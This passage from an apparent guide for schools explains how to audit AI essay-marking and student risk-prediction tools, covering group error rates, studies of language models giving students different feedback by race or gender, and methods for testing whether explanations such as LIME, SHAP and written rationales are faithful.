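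The teachers may also be biased. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) cites research in which teachers gave minority students more praise and less substantive criticism, and had lower expectations of English learners. If teachers mark English learners too harshly, a tool that does the same will look accurate when compared with their marks. Hiding students' names from the teachers helps, but the phrasing of an essay can still suggest who wrote it.

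Error rates estimated from small groups are very uncertain. With ten of 25 English learners marked too low, the true rate could be from about 21% to 61%. If the machine marked two of 12 students with disabilities too low, the range would be 2% to 48%, and the school could not tell whether their rate was above or below the overall 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, the school would need about 200 essays from each group, so most schools would again have to pool data.

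The school should also choose the groups before it sees the results. If it makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Equal error rates don't guarantee that a flag means the same thing for every group. Suppose a warning system catches 60% of the students who will fail and wrongly flags 10% of those who will pass, in both of two groups:

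| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students who fail | 400 | 100 |
| True flags (60% of those who fail) | 240 | 60 |
| False flags (10% of those who pass) | 60 | 90 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |

As with the cheating detector, precision depends on how common the condition is. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate (the share of each group that fails), then:

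precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The supplier could raise group B's precision to 80% by cutting its false flags from 90 to 15. But group B's false-positive rate would then fall to 1.7%, so a student who was going to pass would be six times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

An imperfect system can have equal precision and equal false-positive rates across groups only if it catches very different shares of the students who will fail in each group. For example, group A could keep its 60 false flags and have a precision of 40% only if it had 40 true flags. The system would then miss 360 of the 400 students in group A who fail.

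A school has to decide which measure matters most based on what happens to flagged students. It should compare false-positive rates between groups if flagged students are moved to an easier course, and sensitivity if they get tutoring. Precision matters to staff who have to decide how seriously to take a flag.

### Predicting who will graduate from college

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) compared errors in predictions of college success across racial groups. They used a nationally representative survey of American students who were in tenth grade in 2002. They predicted whether each student who had attended a four-year college had a bachelor's degree eight years after the student was due to finish high school. The predictions used 27 facts, including grades, family background and features of the high school.

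The researchers tried four types of model, none of them a deep network: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees combined) and a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two classes. They trained each model on 80% of the students, tested it on the rest and repeated this for 30 random splits. The models had similar accuracy, averaging 77%.

The table gives results for the random forest. A flag here means the model predicts that the student will not graduate. The precision figures are calculated from the paper's rounded results.

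| Group | Graduated | Graduates wrongly flagged | Non-graduates flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 73% | 6% | 27% | 63% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 35% | 53% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 72% | 66% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 67% | 74% |

The model was more likely to wrongly flag Black graduates than White graduates, but its flags were more often correct for Black students than for White students. It also missed about two-thirds of the White students who did not graduate, compared with a third of the Black students who did not.

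Gándara and colleagues note that the harm depends on how a college uses the predictions. A college that used them for admissions could turn away Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If it used them to offer support, the same errors could direct more help to Black and Hispanic students, although staff might also come to expect less of them.

In AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, Gándara recommends training staff about possible bias so that they can put individual predictions in context. The training would have to be specific, because an adviser who knew only that the model wrongly flags more Black graduates might start to discount flags for Black students, even though those flags were right more often than flags for any other group in the table.

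When the researchers combined groups, comparing White and Asian students with everyone else, they could no longer see that some of the models were more biased against Black students than against Hispanic students. Results for the smaller groups also varied more from one random split to another.

The researchers then tested four ways to reduce the gaps, and reported the results mainly for the random forest:

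- Giving more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups had little effect.
- Altering other facts, such as native language and family composition, so that they revealed less about a student's race narrowed the gaps, especially for Black students.
- Adding a fairness constraint to the training worked best, but some of the gaps remained.
- A second method that adjusted the training narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in the share of each group predicted to graduate.

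The first three methods reduced accuracy by only 1% to 2%. The fourth raised it by 10 to 17 points. This is surprising because fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy, so other researchers should try to reproduce the result. No method eliminated the disparities, so a supplier that claims to have corrected its model for bias should provide the error rates for each group after the correction.

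### The same essay with a different student

In a paired-input test, the essay stays the same, so a difference between the outputs can't come from the quality of the writing. It can still come from chance, because a language model may respond differently to the same request. If a tool's marks for identical submissions often differ by a point, a 12 for an essay under the name "Emily" and an 11 under "Juan" could easily be due to chance. An average gap of half a point over 100 essays could be meaningful. If the individual gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance would rarely produce an average gap of more than 0.3. The school should also submit some essays twice unchanged to measure how much the outputs vary by chance.

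Tan and colleagues asked four language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars was natural. The researchers told the models to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that would best address the student's needs. They then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino", and requested comments on the same essays again.

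The table shows some of the words that became more or less common. For English learners and students with a learning disability, the comparison is with feedback for a student the prompt did not describe.

| Description of the student | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, tense, correct | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter | analysis, argument, reasoning |
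| Black (compared with White) | experience, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Hispanic (compared with White) | cultural, family, English | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Asian (compared with White) | culture, respect, polished | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Female (compared with male) | love, feel, empathy | claim, data, detail |
| Low-achieving (compared with high-achieving) | spelling, unclear, proofread | compelling, potential, nuanced |
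| Unmotivated (compared with motivated) | let's, love, interesting | clarity, structure, nuanced |

GPT-4o reminded a student described as an English learner to capitalise "I", but suggested that a student with no description add more specific examples or evidence. One comment for a girl began, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!"

To measure the change, the researchers counted how often the 20 most distinctive words for each description appeared, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic. Describing the student as an English learner raised the share of its distinctive words in the feedback from 4.9% to 8.7%. Describing the student as Black raised the share from 1.0% to 2.9%. The researchers chose these words from the same feedback, so the increases may be somewhat smaller on new essays. Describing the student as White also raised the share of words typical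 of feedback for Black students, to 1.4%, so mentioning any race had some effect.

The study measured the words used in the comments, not marks. It doesn't show that the comments were wrong or that they would have led students to revise less well. Still, an English learner whose comments are mainly about spelling gets less help with argument than another student who wrote the same essay.

Sparks (2026) reports in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the researchers did not test the latest models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, but that classroom tools such as MagicSchool commonly run on models like the ones they tested. Tan and colleagues doubt that larger or newer models will solve the problem, but a school should still repeat the test on the version it uses.

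### Gendered words and names

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 student essays that contained gendered words. In one experiment, they swapped those words, changing "he" to "she" or the reverse. In another, they left the essay unchanged but told the model that the student was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

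The researchers converted the feedback into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and measured the distance between the feedback on the two versions of each essay. Replacing male words with female ones changed the feedback from all six models more than would be expected by chance, but the reverse had no clear effect on any of them. Naming the student changed the feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but had no detectable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two DeepSeek models.

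These changes are hard to attribute to gender alone. The descriptions of John and Emily differ in name, pronoun and type of school, and any of these could have caused the changes. Some word swaps also altered an essay's content. In one essay, "Seagoing Cowboys" became "Seagoing Cowgirls". The Seagoing Cowboys were a real group who looked after livestock on relief ships in the 1940s, so a teacher might reasonably comment on the mistake.

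The chance comparison, which used random pairs of feedback from across the essays, also gave a puzzling result. These pairs should be further apart than two sets of comments on the same essay, but when the researchers submitted unchanged essays twice, the distances were almost the same as for the random pairs (0.161 in both cases for GPT-5 mini). A school that copies this method should first check that its measure can distinguish comments on the same essay from comments on different ones.

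Du and colleagues also looked at the wording of a sample of the feedback and report that John got more language that supported his independence, such as "you could", while Emily got more direct instructions. But in GPT-4o mini's feedback, the gap between them was small, with rates of supportive language of 28 per 100 words for John and 27.1 for Emily. Alex, whose gender the prompt left open, got the least, at 25.5.

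### Writing style

*Marked Pedagogies* changed only the description of the student. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) changed the style of the answers instead. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three other versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In one mathematics answer, "2x = 8" became "2x is becoming 8".

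Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, marked the original and rewritten answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language. They still gave the rewritten essays lower marks. The average losses were:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
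| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the only significant loss was 0.40 points, when Qwen graded mathematics answers with non-native phrasing.

In Jadhav and colleagues' study, the models gave most mathematics answers close to full marks, and their marks were almost unrelated to the researchers' marks. This weakens the case for the study's recommendation to limit automated marking to subjects with objective answers. A marker that gives nearly everyone full marks will treat groups equally but find few mistakes.

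The essay results have a different weakness. Rewriting an essay in slang can make its argument less precise, and no independent markers checked that the content had stayed the same. A school that repeats this test should have teachers blind-mark the content of both versions.

Whether lower marks for style are unfair depends on the rubric. The Massachusetts tests award points for the conventions of English, so grammar errors should lower the mark, but the instructions in this experiment ruled out any such penalty.

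This kind of test can help explain a gap in error rates. The school in the 100-essay example could take the ten essays that the machine marked too low, correct the grammar without changing the arguments, and resubmit them. If the marks rise and the rubric doesn't cover grammar, the school has probably found a cause. It should also correct some of the other students' essays to see whether the machine penalises their grammar errors in the same way.

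### Why removing names is not enough

A supplier may say that its system can't discriminate because it never receives students' names, race or gender. Leaving these out can help. Tan and colleagues found that explicit descriptions had a stronger and more consistent effect than names, so a teacher can avoid much of the problem by not telling the tool that a student is Hispanic or unmotivated. But the tool may also get these descriptions from student records if the school connects it to the learning platform.

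Even without names or descriptions, students' work contains clues about who they are, so a tool that penalises non-native phrasing can put English learners at a disadvantage. Jadhav and colleagues wrote essays with no named authors, and non-native phrasing still lowered the marks.

Prediction models have a similar problem, because facts such as native language or the type of school can partly stand in for race. Gándara and colleagues describe a 2021 study of dropout predictions at a large American university. Racial disparities largely persisted whether or not the models used protected characteristics such as race, and including these characteristics made the predictions slightly fairer. In another study, of community colleges in Virginia, leaving them out changed accuracy by less than 1%.

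Deleting the fields altogether would also prevent the school from comparing error rates. The school should keep the fields separate from the data the system receives and give access only to the people who run the audit.

### When a difference is legitimate

Some differences in treatment are deliberate. A student with a learning disability may have a support plan that calls for short, simple instructions, and an English learner may want extra help with verb tenses. Tan and colleagues agree that adapting feedback to a student can be better than ignoring who the student is, but they want the approach to be explicit so that teachers can question it.

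Marks and feedback need different rules. If a mark is meant to measure quality of argument, the same essay should get the same mark whoever wrote it. Feedback can differ if the difference responds to something the student needs and the student still gets the help that others receive. The school can turn this into a requirement that a paired-input test can check. For example, an essay labelled as an English learner's may get extra comments on language, but it must get at least as many comments on evidence and argument as the same essay without the label.

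The adaptation should also be based on information about the individual student. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving the tool background about students. Instead, she might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and the goal is four or five. The tool can then adjust its advice without relying on assumptions about what students from a particular group need.

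### Who should decide

People who know the same classrooms may still disagree about what is biased. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators at two elementary schools on Oʻahu, Hawaiʻi. The workshops dealt with AI-generated teaching materials, not marking. One example was a mathematics puzzle about picking pineapples, meant for children in Honolulu. Most participants found it offensive because of the role of pineapple plantations in Hawaiʻi's colonisation, but some in one workshop saw no bias.

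Knowledge of Hawaiian culture also varied. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not tell that an AI-generated picture of one was wrong. A Native Hawaiian participant in another workshop rejected the picture and predicted that many new teachers from the mainland would use it without questioning it. The researchers would have missed the error if they had relied on a vote among people who didn't recognise the object.

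Zhao and colleagues propose a tool that lets less experienced users report a possible problem and sends the report to someone with more cultural knowledge. A school could do the same when it reviews differences in feedback, for instance by asking a specialist in teaching English learners whether extra grammar comments are useful. It should also record disagreements, because most teachers may miss a stereotype that is obvious to the students it describes.

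The educators also disagreed about who should be in charge of such audits. Participants in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government or political involvement, and some in a third preferred to let each school decide for itself. So a school can't assume that its staff will accept whoever it appoints, and it should settle who has the final say before the results come in. The workshops included only educators, but students and their families should also have a say in which differences are acceptable when the output is a student's mark or feedback.

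## Generating explanations and testing whether they are true to the model

Error rates and paired-input tests show how a system treats groups of students, but a teacher with one flagged student needs to know what in that student's record produced the flag. Post-hoc explanation methods are meant to identify this. Someone still has to check that the explanation is faithful to the model, because a false explanation can sound as reasonable as a true one.

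Suppose a neural network predicts the risk of failing a course from two inputs, attendance and average quiz mark. One student has attended 60% of classes and averages 45% on quizzes. The network gives this student a risk of 0.80, and the school flags everyone above 0.50. Four methods could explain the flag.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one student. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, describe the procedure in five steps:

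1. Choose the student whose prediction needs explaining.
2. Create many artificial students with slightly different values, such as 57% attendance and a 48% quiz average, and run them through the network.
3. Give more weight to the artificial students who most resemble the real one.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the network's predictions for the artificial students.
5. Read the explanation from the simple model's weights.

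For the flagged student, the result might be:

risk ≈ 0.80 − 0.004 × (attendance − 60) − 0.010 × (quiz average − 45)

An extra percentage point on quizzes lowers the risk by 0.010, and an extra point of attendance lowers it by 0.004. Near this student, quizzes therefore matter more than twice as much as attendance. The formula fails further from this student's values. For example, it implies that the student would need 135% attendance to bring the risk down to 0.50.

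LIME draws the artificial students at random, so a second run can give different weights. The software also limits the simple model to ten inputs by default. If a network has hundreds of inputs, the rest get no weight, even if the network uses them. Whoever runs LIME should check how closely the simple model reproduces the network's predictions for the artificial students, because the weights do not describe the network if the fit is poor.

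### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between the network's prediction for the student and an average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. The rule comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a payoff among players who worked together. The software estimates what the network would predict from only some of the inputs, typically by filling in the others with values from other students and averaging the results.

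| Inputs known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Attendance only | 0.50 |
| Quizzes only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

An input's credit is the average of what it adds across all possible orders of the inputs. Attendance raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.50 if it comes first, and from 0.40 to 0.80 if it comes after quizzes.

- Attendance: ½ × [(0.50 − 0.30) + (0.80 − 0.40)] = 0.30
- Quizzes: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.30) + (0.80 − 0.50)] = 0.20

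The two credits add up to 0.50, the full difference between 0.30 and 0.80, but they don't show how the inputs combine. Attendance alone raises the risk by 0.20, and quizzes alone raise it by 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the network has both, and SHAP splits it equally between them.

SHAP gives more weight to attendance, while LIME gives more to quizzes. Both can be right, because LIME describes how small changes to this student's values affect the prediction, and SHAP compares the student's values with other students' values. For example, the network's prediction may barely change when attendance rises from 60% to 65% but change a lot when it rises to 90%.

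The credits also depend on the comparison group. If the software compared this student only with students who already receive support, and their average risk was 0.60, the credits would add up to 0.20.

Two inputs give four combinations to evaluate, and each further input doubles the number. Forty-two inputs would give more than four trillion, so the software evaluates only a sample. Filling in values also creates unlikely students, such as one with 60% attendance and a 98% quiz average, and the network's predictions for them affect the credits.

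SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to the model's prediction, but it doesn't identify what caused the student's difficulty. The student may be looking after a sick parent, which would lower both attendance and quiz marks. A student who stays away out of boredom would get the same SHAP values if the model's inputs were the same.

A faithful explanation can still help a teacher catch a wrong prediction. If the register wrongly shows the student as absent for several weeks, the large credit for attendance gives the teacher a reason to check the register.

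### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would flip the output. For the flagged student, it might be a quiz average of 75% or attendance of 82%. Because the method queries the network itself, it can find the change in attendance that LIME's formula missed.

Designers search for such changes in different ways. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) describes MC-LIME, which changes one input at a time, then pairs, then larger groups, until the prediction flips. DiCE looks for several alternatives that are close to the student's real values but differ from one another. The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) identifies what must be present in a student's record, or absent from it, for the prediction to stand. Designers also have to decide how to measure the "smallest" change, for instance whether 22 more points of attendance is smaller than 30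 more points on quizzes.

A school can easily test a counterfactual by entering the altered values and checking whether the flag disappears, but this doesn't show whether a smaller change would also have worked.

Counterfactuals are also easy to mistake for advice. *An effect analysis of the balancing techniques on the counterfactual explanations* (2024) points out that such explanations are effective only if the inputs are actionable and causal. If the flagged student is ten weeks into a twelve-week course, perfect attendance from now on would raise the total to only 67%, so the student cannot reach 82%. Other changes are possible but useless. If a network counts how many videos a student opens, the student could lower the predicted risk by opening videos without watching them.

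### Written rationales

A language model can explain a prediction in a sentence, such as "This student is at risk because attendance is low and quiz marks are weak." Even if the same model made the prediction, it generates the explanation like any other text, by predicting likely words. Nothing in that process checks the explanation against the calculation that produced the risk score.

A separate language model can also put another method's results into words, as *iLLuMinaTE* does with LIME, CEM and MC-LIME. With LIME, for example, errors can then arise in the weights, which may misdescribe the network, and in the text, which may misdescribe the weights. Errors in the text are easy to spot if the supplier shows the weights next to it.

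A teacher can reject some rationales using only a list of the system's inputs. A rationale based on the flagged student's motivation can't be faithful, because the network received only attendance and quiz marks.

### Five explainers and five courses

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, tested how much the choice of explanation method matters. They used click records from five online courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and trained one neural network per course to predict who would pass. The inputs were 42 weekly measures, such as the share of videos a student watched and the time between quiz attempts. After the researchers removed students who had dropped out early, 19,805 remained. The networks' success rates, averaged across passing and failing students, ranged from 91% to 97%.

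The researchers then applied five explainers (LIME, DiCE, CEM and two versions of SHAP) to the same networks and the same 100 students per course. In a course on digital signal processing, the explainers' lists of the five most important measures contained 13 different measures in total. LIME assigned nearly all the importance to a few measures in the second half of the course. CEM also identified behaviour in the first week as important.

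Swamy and colleagues used two statistics to compare the methods across all five courses. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two methods rank the measures in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Jensen-Shannon distance compares the importance scores themselves and is 0 if they are identical.

- LIME had low rank correlations with every other method in all five courses, and the largest distances from them.
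- The two versions of SHAP, which work in almost the same way, agreed closely.
- DiCE's scores were closer to SHAP's than CEM's were, although DiCE and CEM are both counterfactual methods.

When the researchers plotted the explanations, the points grouped by explanation method rather than by course. LIME's explanations for a signal processing course looked more like its explanations for a course on African cities than like SHAP's for the same signal processing course. A university that changed its explanation software could therefore give advisers a different account of the same student, even if the prediction stayed the same.

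Part of LIME's distance from the other methods probably comes from its limit on the number of inputs. The methods also measure different things, as the example of the flagged student shows, so some disagreement is legitimate. The comparison can't show which explanation was faithful, and it covered only one type of network.

The researchers tried to check the explanations against the signal-processing lecturer's map of which topics build on which. They trained new networks to predict how students would do on the assignments in weeks 5 and 9, and tested LIME, one version of SHAP and CEM. Week 5 builds on week 4, and all three methods gave some importance to what students did in week 4. Week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME's explanations did not show this, and the other two methods gave those weeks only modest importance.

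But Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not have relied on the earlier weeks. If they didn't, an explanation that left those weeks out was faithful. Because the map describes the course, matching it shows only that an explanation is plausible, which is a weaker result than showing that it is faithful.

### Opposite reasons and random starting points

In a follow-up, *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on nine courses. They again found no strong agreement between the methods, and the 26 educators they interviewed did not consistently prefer either one.

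In courses on numerical analysis and geomatics, SHAP treated trying many different quiz problems as a sign that a student would do badly, while LIME treated it as neutral or as a good sign. An adviser relying on these explanations could tell the same student to do more problems or fewer, depending on the method.

Retraining a network on the same data can also change its explanations, because training starts from random weights and can produce a different network each time. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, studied about 15,000 students in six courses and found that changing only the starting weights could produce vastly different counterfactual explanations.

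Explanations of two networks can differ even when each is faithful to its own network, because the networks can make equally good predictions from different patterns in the data. A student could therefore get a new reason for the same risk score after a supplier retrains its model. Swamy found that explanations became more consistent, with no loss of accuracy, when training included examples altered to mislead the network. Consistent explanations are useful to an adviser, but they may still be wrong about how the model reached its score.

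### The deletion test

A deletion test checks faithfulness more directly. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation cites and checks whether the output changes. For the flagged student, replacing attendance with other students' values lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.40, and doing the same with quizzes lowers it to 0.50. An explanation that cited only quizzes would therefore omit attendance, which has the larger effect.

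The history teacher can run a similar test without specialist software. The marking tool gave the essay 11 out of 20 and criticised a new claim in the conclusion, so the teacher can delete that claim and resubmit the essay. If the mark stays at 11, the teacher has no evidence that the claim lowered it.

The result can mislead in several ways:

- **Length.** Any deletion makes the essay shorter, which may affect the mark. The teacher should also delete other sentences of the same length, chosen at random, and compare the changes.
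- **Repetition.** If two sentences make the same point, deleting one may change nothing, even though the mark depends on the point. The teacher should then delete both.
- **Gaps.** Removing a sentence can make the next one hard to follow, and the mark may fall for that reason. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one can reduce the problem.
- **Chance.** As in a paired-input test, the teacher should also resubmit the original unchanged.

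Even a clear change shows only that the passage affected the mark. If the mark rises to 12 when the new claim is removed, the tool may have penalised the claim, or it may simply give higher marks to essays with short conclusions. The teacher can distinguish between these explanations by replacing the claim with a sentence of the same length that sums up the argument.

### Deleting sentences from classroom transcripts

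*From Scoring to Explanations*, published in June 2026, used deletion tests to compare SHAP with sentences chosen by language models. The texts were transcripts of American elementary mathematics lessons, which trained observers had divided into 15-minute segments and rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Marking an essay is a similar task for a model, since it also involves scoring a long text against a rubric.

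The researchers trained eight fairly small language models, such as BERT, on 4,775 segments and tested them on another 1,230. They used SHAP to find the ten sentences that most influenced each score. They also had nine large language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, score the same test segments without training on the task, and asked each to list the ten most influential sentences. Then they deleted the sentences one at a time and had the model rescore the segment after each deletion.

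The table shows the average fall in score per deleted sentence for the six models that the researchers also tested with random deletions. A negative number means the score rose.

| Scoring model | Sentences chosen by | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 235B | 0.039 | −0.004 |
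| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral Small | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Across all 17 models, ten deletions lowered the score by an average of about 0.18 points with SHAP and 0.17 points with the language models' choices. The largest effect in the table came from Qwen's own choices. These figures alone don't establish the researchers' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' choices.

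The two methods were also applied to different kinds of scoring model. The small models gave nearly every segment a score close to 4, so their scores had little room to change, while the large models used more of the scale. Measured in standard deviations of each model's scores, ten deletions lowered the score by an average of about 0.6 with SHAP and 0.17 with the language models' choices. This calculation favours SHAP, but it still compares different models.

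The researchers partly addressed the problem by swapping the sentence lists. When they deleted the large models' choices from the small models' input, the scores changed much less than when they deleted SHAP's choices. This tests both lists on the same model, but SHAP had an advantage because it had queried that model, while the large language models had to guess what a different model relied on. The researchers also deleted the top sentence SHAP had found for a small model from a large model's input, which often caused a large jump in the large model's score. This is better evidence for SHAP because it had not queried the large model.

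A fairer test would apply SHAP to a large language model and compare the result with the sentences that the same model lists. It would also ask the model to explain its own score. In this study, the models were told that an expert had given the score, so they were explaining what they took to be someone else's judgement. They also listed only sentence numbers, so the results may not apply to the paragraphs of reasons that marking tools write.

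Whichever method is more faithful, the language models' explanations differed from SHAP's. On average, their lists of ten sentences had only one or two in common. The language models' choices included "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side," which an observer could easily see as feedback because the teacher is restating a student's reasoning. SHAP's choices included "1, 2, 3." and "635."

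SHAP's choices look worse, but they may describe the small models accurately. The best of these models was off by an average of 0.96 points, no better than giving every segment the same middling score. If a model relies on "635." to judge feedback, a faithful explanation should show this, whereas a more sensible-looking list would hide it. Relying on "635." would be a good reason not to use the model.

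### What happens when researchers intervene inside the network

Deletion tests treat the scoring model as a closed box. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang and colleagues examined models' internals, using 25 language models and 75 test responses. They found that shifting a model's internal state along the direction for the wrong criterion raised a score almost as much as shifting it along the direction for the right one.

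To find the directions, the researchers took 26 strong responses and had a language model write versions of each, with each version damaged on a single criterion. For example, one version had broken verb forms but correct spelling, and another had the reverse. Two trained raters, working separately, identified the damaged criterion in all 104 versions. For each criterion, the researchers then subtracted the damaged versions' average activations from the originals'.

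On the two longer writing tasks, the criteria had partly separate directions, so the networks distinguished between the criteria. For five of the six criteria, adding the criterion's own direction raised scores by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points for responses damaged on that criterion. The direction for the sixth, relevance of argument, had no detectable effect.

But the directions did not act separately on the score. For the four criteria with a reliable effect, Huang and colleagues compared a matching direction with a mismatched one ten times, and the matching direction had no detectable advantage in any comparison. Overlap between the directions might have hidden a difference, so they also tested each pair with the overlap removed. The matching direction then raised the score by 0.09 points and the mismatched one by 0.08, a gap that could be due to chance.

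If a marking tool worked this way, a comment such as "one point lost for grammar" would make the calculation sound more precise than it was. The grammar errors might have lowered the mark, but by changing a general impression of quality that spelling or vocabulary could have changed just as easily. Human markers can have the same problem, known as the halo effect, when their overall impression of an essay influences their marks for each criterion. The networks may have learned this from human writing about quality, but the researchers couldn't check because the 75 responses had only overall human scores.

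There are several reasons why deployed markers may behave differently:

- All 25 were base models. Further training to follow instructions or apply a rubric could make the criteria more independent.
- Even the largest was far smaller than many commercial models.
- The responses came from one English test, and each direction came from only five to 12 pairs of responses.
- The researchers used one scoring prompt and one kind of intervention, so a different method might find separate controls.

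The models' modest agreement with human raters probably doesn't explain the result, because the matching direction's advantage was still only 0.011 points in the seven models that agreed most with the raters.

A school can run a simpler version of this experiment on any tool that gives a separate mark for each criterion. The school takes 20 essays the tool has already marked, adds only spelling mistakes, and resubmits them. The marks for spelling should fall and the marks for evidence should stay the same. If both fall, the tool's marks for evidence partly reflect spelling. Teachers should mark both versions too, because they may also give lower marks for evidence when the spelling is worse (a halo effect), which would make the tool's behaviour look normal.

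### A protocol for testing explanations

A school should test a tool's explanations before presenting them to teachers or students as the reasons for its output. About 25 essays or student records are enough for a first test, and they should include some for which the tool's output was wrong. A teacher can test written comments by resubmitting essays. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals need many queries and some programming, so the school may have to ask the supplier or a university to run them.

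1. **Repeat the explanation.** Request it three times for each unchanged case and count how often the main reason stays the same. Do this again after the supplier retrains or replaces the model.
2. **Compare two methods.** For a risk score, run both LIME and SHAP, or check one of them against a counterfactual. A different order of importance may have an innocent cause. If one method says that an input raises the risk and the other says that it lowers it, staff shouldn't act on either until someone has changed the input and seen what happens. Agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because both methods test the model on artificial students and can share the same errors.
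3. **Run a deletion test.** For each essay, delete the passage that the comment blames or praises, and then, from a fresh copy, a random passage of the same length. Count the essays in which the cited passage changes the mark more. If the comments were no better than random, this would happen in 18 or more of 25 essays only about 2% of the time. Ties count against the comments.
4. **Try a case whose answer is known.** To check an explainer, run it on a model simple enough to work out by hand. For the formula from the start of this reference, which predicts failure from missed deadlines and logins, LIME should give about +0.13 per missed deadline and −0.05 per login for a student with three missed deadlines and two logins. To check a marking tool, submit the same essay with and without a note that the student usually gets low marks. If the note reliably lowers the mark and the comment never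 mentions it, the comment has left out a real cause.

If the comments fail these tests, the school can still use the marks, provided the marks have passed their own audit. It should switch the comments off or tell students that they are suggestions for improvement and not the reasons for the mark. Otherwise, a student may spend a week correcting a fault that didn't lower the mark and then appeal when the mark doesn't change.

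## Choosing models whose workings can be inspected

If staff can read a model themselves, their school doesn't need to test separate explanations of it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched a model on every input could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and users usually can't tell which.

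Rudin also found that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on structured data, such as tables of grades and attendance. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

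For predictions about students, the evidence mostly supports Rudin on accuracy. When Gándara and colleagues predicted who would graduate from college, logistic regression and a single decision tree were about as accurate as a random forest. In the comparison that Khosravi and colleagues cite, deep learning did better only on large datasets, which few schools have, although a national supplier might. A supplier that offers a neural network for risk prediction should therefore show how much more accurate it is than a regression when both are tested on students from a later year than the training data.

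### A points table for risk

A points table is a regression with rounded weights. Suppose a college fits a logistic regression to its past records, using three yes-or-no facts, and gets these weights:

| Fact about the student | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz average below 50% | 1.6 | 3 |
| Attendance below 80% | 1.1 | 2 |
| Three or more missed deadlines | 0.5 | 1 |

The college divides each weight by 0.5 and rounds the result. With a constant of −3, the probability of failing is then 1/(1 + e^(3 − 0.5*T*)), where *T* is the student's total points. This gives 5% for no points, 18% for three, 38% for five and 50% for six.

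The student from the previous section, with 60% attendance and a quiz average of 45%, gets five points if no deadlines were missed. If the college flags everyone with four or more points, an adviser can work out without software that both facts were needed for the flag. If the register is wrong and attendance was really 85%, the adviser can recalculate the total by hand as three, which removes the flag.

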